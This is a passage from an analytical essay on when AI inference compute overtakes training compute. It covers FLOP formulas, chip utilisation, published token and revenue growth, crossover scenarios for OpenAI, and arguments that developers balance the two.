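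That is close to the worst case. The formula assumes that every token attends to the whole context, but tokens near the beginning have few tokens before them to attend to. Halving the attention terms to correct for this moves the break-even point to about 1.1D. Attention also takes a smaller share of compute in wider models, because parameter count grows faster with width than attention compute does. Developers can also restrict attention during training. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where the developers stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents, attention took only about 2% of pre-training FLOP.

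Including reused text in a token count, by contrast, makes inference compute look too large. When an agent sends the same long document with each request, the server can store its earlier calculations and skip most of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists this cached input at $1 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price.

### Mixture-of-experts and looped models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Counting only the parameters active for each token gives the right FLOP, but the inactive ones must also stay in memory, and a busy server reads nearly all of them because different users' tokens need different experts. Epoch AI calculates that serving Kimi K2.6 requires reading 500 gigabytes of weights from memory at each generation step. Two models with the same number of active parameters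 can therefore use the same FLOP but quite different amounts of chip time.

For looped models, by contrast, 2P is too low, because they use some parameters more than once per token, which adds computation without adding parameters. OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra this way, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). A layer used twice should count twice, so the sizes in the GPT-6 Astra table stand for parameters multiplied by the number of times they are used. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (新智元, 2026), said that the company's most advanced models are at most twice as deep as GPT-4, counting the repeated steps. That limits how large the correction can be, although he gave no figure for compute per token.

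Looping doesn't change the 3D rule itself, provided that the model makes the same number of passes in training and in use.

### Reinforcement learning

The 6PD rule also assumes that training consists of reading existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes attempts, which takes 2P FLOP per token, and training on them takes another 6P. Each token that is both written and trained on therefore raises the break-even point by four tokens. Each token in an attempt that the developer discards raises it by one.

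Leaving out the compute used after pre-training hardly mattered when most developers used 100 times as much for pre-training, which Epoch AI says was normal until about September 2024. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, the break-even point doubles from 3D to 6D, where D is the number of pre-training tokens. The GPT-6 Astra figures avoid this problem if the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers the whole run, because they start from total compute and don't need D.

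### FLOP and chip-hours give different crossovers

To generate a token, a chip fetches the model's weights from memory and does a small amount of arithmetic with each one. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so much of the chip's computing capacity sits idle. Servers reduce this idle capacity by generating replies for many users at once and using each fetched weight for all of them. Reading a prompt is more efficient because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together, as it does in training.

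*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) considers an Nvidia H20 chip generating 64 replies at once. The chip does about 11 FLOP for each byte fetched from memory, but could do 74 in the time one byte takes to arrive. Even with memory running at 80% of its top speed, utilisation is only 12%. Faster arithmetic hardware would not fix this, which is why Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates inference chips by their memory and communication as well as their FLOP per second.

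Measured utilisation for writing is mostly at or below that level. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) tested models that handle speech and text on a single H100. With well-optimised software, two of them reached about 10% and a smaller one reached 3.3%. One of the 10% models reached 0.1% with basic software that handled requests one at a time.

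Training achieves higher utilisation, though by less than the usual rules of thumb suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, and Sardana and colleagues give 40% to 60% as typical. Beam's developers measured 21% in steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Innata-0* (2026) reports 25% for the main part of a video model, or 31% including another component that the training required. These are different models on different chips, so we can't compare them closely with the audio results. Still, they suggest that training has two to three times the utilisation of well-optimised writing, and a factor of three was enough to move S&P's crossover by eight years.

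The break-even point in chip-hours is 3D tokens times the ratio of inference utilisation to training utilisation. If utilisation is 10% for inference and 20% for training, inference overtakes training after 1.5D tokens, half the 3D needed when compute is measured in FLOP.

How much earlier the chip-hour crossover comes depends on the ratio of tokens read to tokens written. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation for training and reading but 1% for writing, and requests with 70 tokens to read and 215 to write, based on chatbot conversations from 2023. With those figures, inference overtakes training in chip-hours after only 0.08D tokens. Epoch AI models a general request today as 8,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing. If utilisation is 20% for training and reading and 5% for writing, inference averages 15% and the break-even point is 2.25D, not far from the FLOP result. For GPT-6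 Astra with one trillion active parameters, the break-even point would be about 350 trillion tokens instead of 470 trillion.

Utilisation is partly a business decision. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost per token and how fast users receive tokens. Serving more users together makes each token cheaper but each reply slower, so a company that sells fast replies uses more chip-hours for the same FLOP.

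Companies can also raise chip utilisation while a model writes, without slowing the writing down. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple writing speed at a given number of users. The main model wastes some arithmetic on wrong guesses, so FLOP per delivered token rises while chip-hours fall. This brings the crossover measured in FLOP and the crossover measured in chip-hours closer together.

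Ordinary monitoring software won't reveal any of this. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip waiting for memory can still register as busy. A company that reports its chips as 90% busy may be using a small fraction of their rated FLOP.

### Training smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the model's quality and looked for the size and amount of training data that would minimise training and inference compute together, or 6PD + 2PT. They found that a developer expecting heavy use should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and that the model should get smaller as expected use grows.

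In one published example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens during inference. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer gives the same quality and uses 17% less total compute. The published figures imply that inference and training use about the same amount of compute with the larger model, but that inference uses only about half as much as training with the smaller one, even though users get the same number of tokens.

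The shift is larger in another example, which assumes 10 trillion tokens of use and the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model. The best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Lifetime inference falls from about twice training compute to about three-quarters of it. Planning for heavy inference therefore keeps inference compute below training compute in this example, which is a problem for forecasts that treat the two as independent. Inference would still exceed training with enough additional use.

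Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to test whether small models keep improving as they are given more data. They found that more data kept helping, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though only the smallest model was trained that far. The gains at such high ratios were smaller than the Chinchilla formula predicts, so the formula probably recommends models that are somewhat too small. All 47 models are far smaller than current leading ones, and the paper predates the large-scale use of reinforcement learning.

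The case for small models is stronger in dollars than in FLOP. For the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of inference, following the Chinchilla rule instead of using a smaller model wastes only 1.3% in FLOP but 36% in cost, because generating text uses the chips inefficiently.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's recent models show that training compute and model size don't always rise with quality. Each earlier GPT generation took around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Instead, its final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which had come out a few months earlier to a disappointing reception.

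Epoch AI attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning. By its rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match one that had needed $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks than it had time for while competitors were ahead of it in coding. Cheaper inference may have been another motive, but Epoch is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could also have trained a large model and then taught a smaller one to imitate it.

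The effect on the break-even point depends on how OpenAI reduced training compute, which it hasn't disclosed. If a developer cuts training compute tenfold by shrinking only the model, the break-even point stays at 3D tokens. If it shrinks the model and the data equally, each falls by a factor of about 3.2, and so does the number of tokens needed to break even. Reasoning models also generate more tokens before they answer, so they reach the break-even point sooner. On Artificial Analysis's standard set of tests, GPT-6 Astra generated 10.3 million tokens at its lowest effort setting and 54.3 million at its highest.

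Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would return to larger training runs, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning as quickly as they had from a small base. A year later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Because of the pause, the growth rate for final training runs depends on which models an analyst follows. Epoch AI put growth at about fivefold a year for the models with the most training compute. But most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 55% a year. The natural logarithms of those two growth factors differ by almost 1.2, more than eight times the growth gap in S&P's forecast. An analyst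 could therefore find that inference never catches up with training if they use the rate for the largest models, or that it soon will if they use the rate for the best-performing models over the same years.

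## How usage is measured and how its growth changes the result

Analysts estimate inference compute from the number of tokens models process and the compute each token takes. Google's published token counts have more than quadrupled in a year, while S&P Global expects inference revenue to grow by only 39% a year. If inference compute grew as fast as tokens, it would overtake training within a year or two from almost any plausible starting ratio. But companies count tokens in different ways, and the compute per token keeps changing.

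### Published token counts

Google has published token counts often enough for us to calculate growth rates. One series covers customers who use its models directly through an API, which connects outside software to a model. The first figure, from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), is 7 billion tokens a minute, and the second, from Google's *Q4 earnings call*, is more than 10 billion. The next two come from Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and the latest comes from Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

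| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Growth over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | about 43% |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | about 60% |
| Q2 2026 | about 22 billion | about 38% |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | about 40% |

API traffic therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year.

A wider series covers all of Google's products, including Search, YouTube and its office software. According to Value The Markets' *Google's Token Processing*, the monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 to about 480 trillion in May 2025, 1.3 quadrillion that October and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew roughly 50-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. Growth also slowed during the second year, from an annual rate of about 11-fold before October to 4.7-fold afterwards. Adding AI answers to a heavily used search engine can produce a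 very large one-time increase in the count.

API customers accounted for a little under a quarter of Google's tokens in October 2025, and for between 22% and 30% in May 2026. Google's total token count therefore mostly measures use of its own products, many of which answer short questions with models that use little compute.

Other figures are harder to turn into a growth rate. Pichai said that nearly 500 Google cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and Microsoft has said that over 250 of its customers were on course to do the same. These counts only set a minimum for total usage. Google's count implies at least about 500 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of its API traffic over roughly the same period. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic and found that the average request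 had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole world processes 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, which is about four times Google's traffic.

AI companies' internal use can be large, and counts of customers' tokens leave it out. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, equal to about 2% of Google's monthly total. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That rate would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it can't last long, but it could make internal use a noticeable part of OpenAI's inference.

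### Converting tokens to compute

To convert tokens into chips, an analyst first separates new tokens from cached ones, whose calculations the server has stored and can reuse. The analyst then multiplies the number of new tokens by the FLOP each one takes, which is roughly twice the number of active parameters plus an additional amount for attention. Dividing the result by the FLOP that a chip actually achieves gives the number of chips.

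Google hasn't disclosed how large its models are. If they average 30 billion active parameters and none of the text is cached, processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, about a fifth of the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. An H100 running at 15% utilisation performs about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a month, so Google would need roughly 490,000 H100s running continuously.

Under the same assumptions, generating the estimated 5 billion tokens a second worldwide would take about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If the average model had 300 billion active parameters, it would take all of those chips. We can therefore infer very little about the inference share from a token count unless we also know the average size of the models.

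Using growth rates avoids part of this problem, because the average size matters only if it changes. The growth factor of inference compute is the growth factor of tokens times that of FLOP per token. If tokens grow fivefold while FLOP per token halves, compute grows 2.5-fold.

When a larger share of tokens is cached, token counts grow faster than compute. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents' long, many-step tasks now dominate production inference, and that in its benchmark of coding agents, the server can reuse stored calculations for over 95% of the input. If a company's traffic grows from 100 tokens, 20 of them cached, to 460 tokens, 368 of them cached, its token count grows 4.6-fold, but the number of tokens it processes from scratch rises only from 80 to 92. The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because each new token must still attend to the cached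 text, and the chip must fetch the stored calculations from memory. Pichai did not say whether Google's API figures include cached tokens.

Token counts also grow faster than compute when users move to smaller models. Google reports strong demand for its cheaper Flash models and says it has cut the cost of an answer in Search's AI Mode to its lowest level since launch. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

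Other changes have the opposite effect. Longer contexts increase the compute each token needs for attention, and larger models increase the compute it needs overall. Nobody outside the companies knows the net effect.

### Newer chips serve more tokens per unit of rated compute

Newer chips would produce more tokens per unit of rated compute than older ones even if models, caching and context lengths stayed the same. In Li's figures, which Epoch AI published on 18 November 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated compute could produce about 1.8 times as many tokens.

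Even if every use of AI chips had kept the same share of the fleet, the number of tokens served to agents could have grown 4.6-fold, so token use can grow very fast without changing inference's share of compute. Google's API traffic grew by about as much, but the match is probably a coincidence, since Google's customers and chips are not typical of the world's.

The 1.8 figure is probably too low for the total change in tokens per unit of compute. Li's measure of inference capacity compares hardware, so it presumably excludes gains from better software, smaller models and caching. The figure may be too high for short chats, because chips with faster memory help most with the long contexts that agents use.

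### Epoch AI's estimate of supply and demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could serve and compared the result with demand. It imagined running one model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips, in racks of 72, would have to give each user at least 35 tokens a second.

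Epoch AI calculated how long a rack takes to read a batch of prompts and write the replies. For each stage, it compared the time spent on arithmetic with the time spent moving data to and from memory. Suppose a rack serves B users at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply. Reading the prompts takes about B milliseconds of arithmetic and hardly any memory time. Writing the replies takes about 0.5B milliseconds of arithmetic but 868 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory time, because the chips must fetch the model's weights again for every token.

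While a rack writes replies for one batch, it can use its spare arithmetic capacity to read the next. The time per batch is then the larger of total arithmetic time, 1.5B, and total memory time, about 869 + 0.5B, where B is the number of users. The two are equal at about 869 users. Adding users raises the rack's output up to that point, but beyond it only slows each reply.

This calculation, with a few refinements, gives a little over 600,000 output tokens a second per rack. Epoch AI then compared its model with 111 real tests of a closely related version of Kimi. The model fit the tests best with chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These assumptions lowered the estimate to 400,000. Together, all the racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion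 with prompts of 25,000, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

Epoch AI found that the fleet's arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory speed 4.1-fold. Arithmetic would eventually become the bottleneck, so Epoch used the 3.4-fold figure for growth in supply.

Epoch AI's estimates of demand are rougher. Token counts from Google and Exponential View suggested growth of around tenfold a year. Epoch AI also estimated demand if all the software engineers who use AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's usage works out at about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. These two figures imply total demand of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

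The levels of usage and capacity alone don't show a shortage. Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second includes input, while Epoch AI's capacity figures count only output. At eight input tokens for each output token, the 5 billion contains about 560 million output tokens, and the chips could serve 36 times as many. Even the highest estimate for engineers, 4 billion, is below the 6 billion the chips could serve at 25,000 tokens of context, the length Epoch AI assumed when converting Apple's and Meta's usage. Demand would exceed capacity only if all those engineers worked with much longer contexts, and then $300 would buy fewer output tokens.

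The spare capacity is also smaller than these ratios imply. Developers use many of the chips for training, leading models are probably larger than Kimi, and Epoch AI's uncalibrated model overestimated the results of real tests fivefold on average.

The case for a "compute crunch" therefore depends mostly on the growth rates. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would use up a 36-fold surplus in 3.3 years. If demand starts at 4 billion and supply at 6 billion, demand would pass supply in under five months. Epoch AI lists several reasons to doubt the comparison. Nobody knows which models produced the tokens or how context lengths changed, and providers cut their prices during the period, which encouraged use. Better models at a given size also attract more demand, while smaller models replace larger ones for easy tasks.

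Google's own figures suggest that usage grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, rather than tenfold, and at an annualized rate of 4.7-fold in the last seven months of that period. Li's later figure for growth in supply, 4.6-fold, is higher than the 3.4-fold that Epoch AI used in May. With the newer numbers, usage and supply grow at almost the same rate.

Demand may still be growing faster than supply. Pichai said in July that Google remained "supply constrained". When a company is short of chips, growth in tokens served reflects how fast supply grew, and demand could have grown much faster.

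### When chips are scarce

When all the chips are in use, inference compute can grow faster than the fleet only by taking chips from other uses. Suppose inference starts with 30% of the fleet and grows 4.6-fold a year while the fleet grows 2.6-fold. Its share rises to 53% after one year and 94% after two. After three, it would need 166% of the fleet. Fast growth in inference can therefore bring the crossover quickly, but that growth must slow to the fleet's rate soon afterwards.

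Growth in the fleet has slowed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the fleet's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

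A single company can increase its compute faster than the industry as a whole because it can rent chips that others would have used. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Both companies' compute is probably growing faster than their spending, since Epoch AI (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. While most of the world's AI chips belong to others, a developer can keep increasing its compute faster than the global total grows, and so expand inference without reducing the compute it uses for research. This becomes harder as its share of the total rises.

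### Revenue as a substitute for token counts

Few developers publish regular token counts, but estimates of their revenue are common. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

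If a company spends a constant fraction of its revenue on inference, its spending on inference grows as fast as its revenue. Revenue is in one respect a better guide to compute than token counts, because a token from a small model usually brings in less money as well as using less compute. Compute grows faster than spending when hardware gets cheaper. If spending triples and performance per dollar rises by 49%, rated compute grows about 4.5-fold.

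The share of revenue spent on inference may not stay constant. If revenue triples while that share falls from 50% to 30%, inference spending grows only 1.8-fold. OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both roughly tripled each year, which would fit a stable share. Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than its compute spending. It may have moved chips from development to inference, or it may earn more from each chip-hour. Which of these happened can't be determined from revenue figures alone.

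Falling prices also make it hard to estimate usage from revenue. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. But many customers move to better and more expensive models as they appear, so the average price per token falls much less. Adjusting OpenAI's revenue growth for the fall in price would suggest that usage grew 39-fold in a year. That might be a reasonable measure of growth in the useful work customers received, but it is far too high as an estimate of growth in tokens or compute.

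Some inference, such as free chats and a developer's internal use, brings in no revenue. Subscription revenue can also understate growth in usage, since a customer on a fixed monthly plan can use twice as many tokens for the same fee.

### Crossover years under three rates of usage growth

The scenarios below apply different rates of token growth to OpenAI. They start from its 2024 spending of $5 billion on development compute and $1.8 billion on inference, and assume that a dollar bought the same rated compute for either use. Development compute grows 2.7-fold a year in every scenario. That rate combines the 1.8-fold rise in OpenAI's development spending between 2024 and 2025 with a 49% gain in performance per dollar.

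The low-growth scenario uses the 4.6-fold rise in Google's API traffic, the middle scenario uses the 6.7-fold rise across all Google's products, and the high-growth scenario uses Epoch AI's estimate that demand grows tenfold. The scenarios assume that OpenAI's usage grows at these rates, that internal use grows as fast as customers' use, that every rate stays constant from 2024, and that OpenAI can get the chips it needs.

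The three columns of dates use different assumptions about how many more tokens OpenAI gets from each unit of rated compute every year. The first assumes no change, and the second uses the 1.8-fold improvement from Li's figures. The third assumes that caching, software and smaller models double that to about 3.5-fold, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

| Yearly growth in tokens | No change in tokens per unit of compute | 1.8-fold improvement | 3.5-fold improvement |
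|---|---|---|---|
| Low (4.6-fold) | 2025.9 | never | never |
| Middle (6.7-fold) | 2025.1 | 2027.0 | never |
| High (tenfold) | 2024.8 | 2025.4 | about 2046 |

If we treat token growth as compute growth, the crossover falls in 2024 or 2025 whichever growth rate we use. If we adjust only for hardware improvement, inference compute grows 2.6-fold, 3.8-fold or 5.7-fold a year, and the crossover comes in 2025 at the earliest. At the lowest rate it never comes, but inference compute grows only slightly more slowly than development compute, so a slightly higher rate would change that result.

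OpenAI's total compute is a partial check on these scenarios. Development and inference together grow 14-fold in two years with high usage growth and the 1.8-fold improvement, and they grow less in the low and middle cases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Development, inference or both therefore probably grew faster than the scenarios assume, but we can't tell which from the total.

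If "training" means only final training runs, inference already used about 3.8 times as much compute as training in 2024. If OpenAI's final runs grew fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, and tokens per unit of compute improved 1.8-fold a year, final runs would overtake inference again around 2026 with low usage growth and in late 2028 with middle growth. With high growth, inference would stay ahead.

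## Why developers may keep training and inference in balance

The scenarios above assume that inference grows with usage while training changes independently. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, argues that the two are linked. A developer can often reach the same quality of answer by training a model more and running it less, or the other way round, and the combination that needs the least total compute uses comparable amounts for each. If he is right, growth in usage raises training as well as inference, and the growth gap tends towards zero.

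Erdil started from an apparent coincidence. OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while developers typically trained models on around 10 trillion. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so training a typical model took almost as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference.

A developer may be able to reduce its total compute by balancing training and inference. Suppose it uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets the model give equally good answers with a tenth of the inference, the developer can use 10 units for each, and total compute falls from 101 units to 20. Erdil concludes that neither use should be ten or more times as large as the other.

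### The cheapest mix

Let T be training compute and q the compute used to answer one query, and suppose that performance equals

a·ln(T) + b·ln(q)

Here a measures how much performance improves when training compute grows by a given percentage, and b measures the same for compute per query. If customers send N queries, total inference compute is I = Nq, so performance also equals a·ln(T) + b·ln(I) − b·ln(N).

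One more FLOP of training improves performance by a/T, and one more FLOP of inference improves it by b/I. If these differ, the developer can move compute to the more productive use and get the same performance for less. The cheapest mix therefore has a/T = b/I, or

T/I = a/b

In this model, the best split between training and inference compute does not depend on the number of queries, so growth in usage alone never makes inference overtake training. If a and b are equal and queries grow tenfold, developers can keep performance constant with the least total compute by multiplying both training and total inference compute by about 3.2, which cuts the compute per query by the same factor.

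A change in a or b can produce one. Reasoning models, for example, may have raised b by making extra compute per query more useful. That would raise the best share of compute for inference even if usage stayed the same.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

The ratio a/b is the exchange rate between training and inference compute. If a developer can cut training compute tenfold by raising inference compute 100-fold, a/b is 2, and inference should take a third of the total. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated such rates in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), published by Epoch AI. The last column below shows the formula's results for their figures.

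| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Implied inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16 times more | 5 times less | 63% |
| Pruning (deleting unimportant weights) | 5 times more | 10 times less | 41% |
| Searching more moves in the board game Hex, weak play | 10 times less | 40 times more | 38% |
| The same, strong play | 40 times less | 13 times more | 59% |
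| Generating many answers, with few chances to check them | 10 times less | 28 times more | 41% |
| Generating many answers, with cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more | 33% |

These rates are averages over each technique's whole range, but the best mix depends on the rate at the developer's current position. The evidence is also narrow. The pruning data come from image models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the last row because it extrapolates well beyond the results it is based on.

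*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate for reasoning models. It compares models with about a tenfold difference in training compute on a set of hard science questions. The less-trained models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold), which would imply an inference share of 42%. But the token counts differ only 14-fold, and a less-trained model is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If it had a third of the active parameters, it would need only about five times as much inference compute, and the implied share would be 60%.

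The estimates support Erdil's claim that neither training nor inference should use far more compute than the other, but they fall on both sides of 50%, so they don't show which should be larger. Pressure to cut costs doesn't settle this either. If a and b are equal, a developer that uses twice as much compute for inference as for training needs only 6% more in total than the minimum. At nine times as much, it needs 67% more. A developer therefore has good reason to avoid extreme splits but little reason to correct a moderate one.

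### Where substitution stops

Each technique works only over a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 on ordinary tasks, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. Erdil thinks his argument is most likely to fail if developers use up every method of saving inference compute and inference still dominates.

Suppose that a and b are equal, that training and inference start out using equal compute, and that additional training can cut the compute per query by at most a factor of ten. Developers reach that limit after a 100-fold rise in queries, when training and inference each use ten times as much compute as before. If queries then grow another tenfold, only inference grows, and its share of total compute reaches 91%. The full 1,000-fold rise in queries would take less than four years if queries grew 6.7-fold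 a year, as Google's tokens recently did.

The example holds performance constant, which leading developers don't do. Better performance requires more compute for both training and inference, and new techniques can extend the range over which one can replace the other. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes model size, amount of training data and number of attempts per problem within a fixed total compute budget. Including the compute used for the attempts favours training small models on far more data than the usual rules recommend, and models trained this way performed better, as predicted. But developers are already using up this way of saving compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

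Inference can't replace training indefinitely either. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens.

### Training comes before revenue

Erdil's calculation compares one model's training with all its later use, but a company trains its next model while customers use the current one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a stylised example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A model costs $1 billion to train and, the following year, $1 billion to run. In that second year the company also spends $10 billion training the next model. The first model's training and inference cost the same, but inference is only 9% of the company's compute spending that year.

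If each model's inference costs as much as its training but comes a year later, inference's share of a year's spending depends on how fast training spending grows. The share is 25% if training spending triples every year and 45% if it grows by 20% a year. Slower growth therefore brings the yearly split closer to equal, even if customers use each model in the same way as before.

Falling hardware prices, by contrast, raise inference's share of FLOP. If inference takes place a year after training and a dollar then buys 49% more compute, equal spending on the two gives inference about 60% of a model's total FLOP.

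Developers also have to guess future demand. Amodei said that reserving and building a data centre takes a year or two, so a company chooses its total compute first and demand then determines the split. If fewer customers arrive than the company expected, research gets more than its planned share. If more arrive, chips move from research to inference. The split in any one year may therefore reflect forecasting errors more than the balance a company wants.

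### Experiments and companies that don't train

The measured exchange rates cover only the compute that trains a particular model. Most development compute goes to experiments, and nobody has published a comparable rate for those. We could add a term e·ln(X) for experiments, where X is the compute they use. The best share for inference would then be b/(a + b + e), which is a third if all three coefficients are equal. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research, training and inference compute as separate choices, but it estimates how well research compute and human labour substitute for each other, which doesn't give us a value for e.

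OpenAI's 2024 spending fits Erdil's prediction whether training means only final runs or all development, since inference cost was within a factor of ten of each. But the prediction is too loose to date a crossover, because it allows inference to be well ahead of training or well behind it.

Companies that only serve open-weight models have no training costs to balance against inference. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dylan Patel*, 2026) that anyone can rent a rack of chips, download a model such as Kimi and earn more than the rack costs. If developers held 60% of the world's AI compute and split it evenly between training and inference, and companies that only serve models held the rest, inference would take 70% of the total.

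### How the GATE model divides compute

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, calculates the split between training and inference instead of assuming it. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's AI compute each year to maximise the long-run value of people's consumption. Compute assigned to training adds to the largest training run so far, and the rest runs "digital workers", AI systems that do tasks alongside people.

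More training lets AI do more kinds of task and reduces the inference compute needed for difficult ones. If a model has less training than a task requires, each digital worker needs more inference compute. By default, GATE multiplies that compute by the square of the shortfall, so a model with a tenth of the required training needs 100 times as much. GATE allows a multiplier of at most 100,000, so a model with less than about 1/316 of the required training can't do the task at all. If a model already has enough training for a task, more training doesn't reduce the inference compute it needs.

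The planner therefore keeps training as long as automating new tasks, or running tasks with less compute, is worth more than adding digital workers. Once the largest run is big enough for every task, further training has no benefit in GATE's equations, and all compute should go to inference. GATE sets this threshold at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP by default, billions of times more than today's largest runs.

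GATE is a poor guide to a crossover date. By default, it starts 2025 with 10²⁸ FLOP a year available for inference, 200 times the size of the largest training run, and both figures are assumptions. It does not model competition between companies and has no category for experimental compute. Epoch AI itself recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers its numerical results much less reliable.

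### When AI does the research

Inference can also grow because AI systems take over research inside a laboratory. The computation they use counts as inference under the definitions used here, even though its purpose is to make the next model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference that is part of a developer's training programme, because he expects the two to affect regulation differently.

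Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to run research agents and 30% for training runs and experiments. Inference accounts for 70% of its compute if we classify by the kind of computation, but only 40% if we classify by purpose. If agents replaced experiments that human researchers used to run, inference could overtake training by the first measure even if the company served no more customers than before.

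Erdil counts research agents as training, because the compute they use doesn't rise with each customer query and their results improve answers for everyone. More customers would then justify running more research agents. Patel expects developers to give customers a shrinking share of compute and to use most of their compute for "forward passes for training". He bases this partly on Anthropic's revenue, which he says has recently grown more slowly while its compute has kept expanding. This evidence is indirect, because lower prices or weaker demand could also slow revenue growth.

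GATE leaves out research done by AI, so it can't show how large this effect might become.

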